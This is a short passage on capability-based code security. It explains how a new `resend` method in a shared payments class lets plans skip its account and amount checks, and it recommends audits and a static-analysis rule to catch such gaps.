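The closest equivalent of a contract is the code that many plans share, such as the `SupplierPayments` class, which checks each account and amount before paying. Suppose a developer later adds a method for repeating failed payments:

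```
  def resend(account: String, amount: Double): Unit =
    bank.pay(account, amount)
```

The developer assumes `pay` has already checked the account and amount. But a plan can call `resend` first, with any account and amount, and the compiler will accept it because the plan still holds only the `payments` capability. The earlier review of `pay` remains correct, and the new lines look harmless on their own, as `donateToReserves` did. This class may stay in use for years, so it deserves a proper audit after every change and a written rule that each of its methods must check the account and amount. A static analyzer could then enforce that rule.
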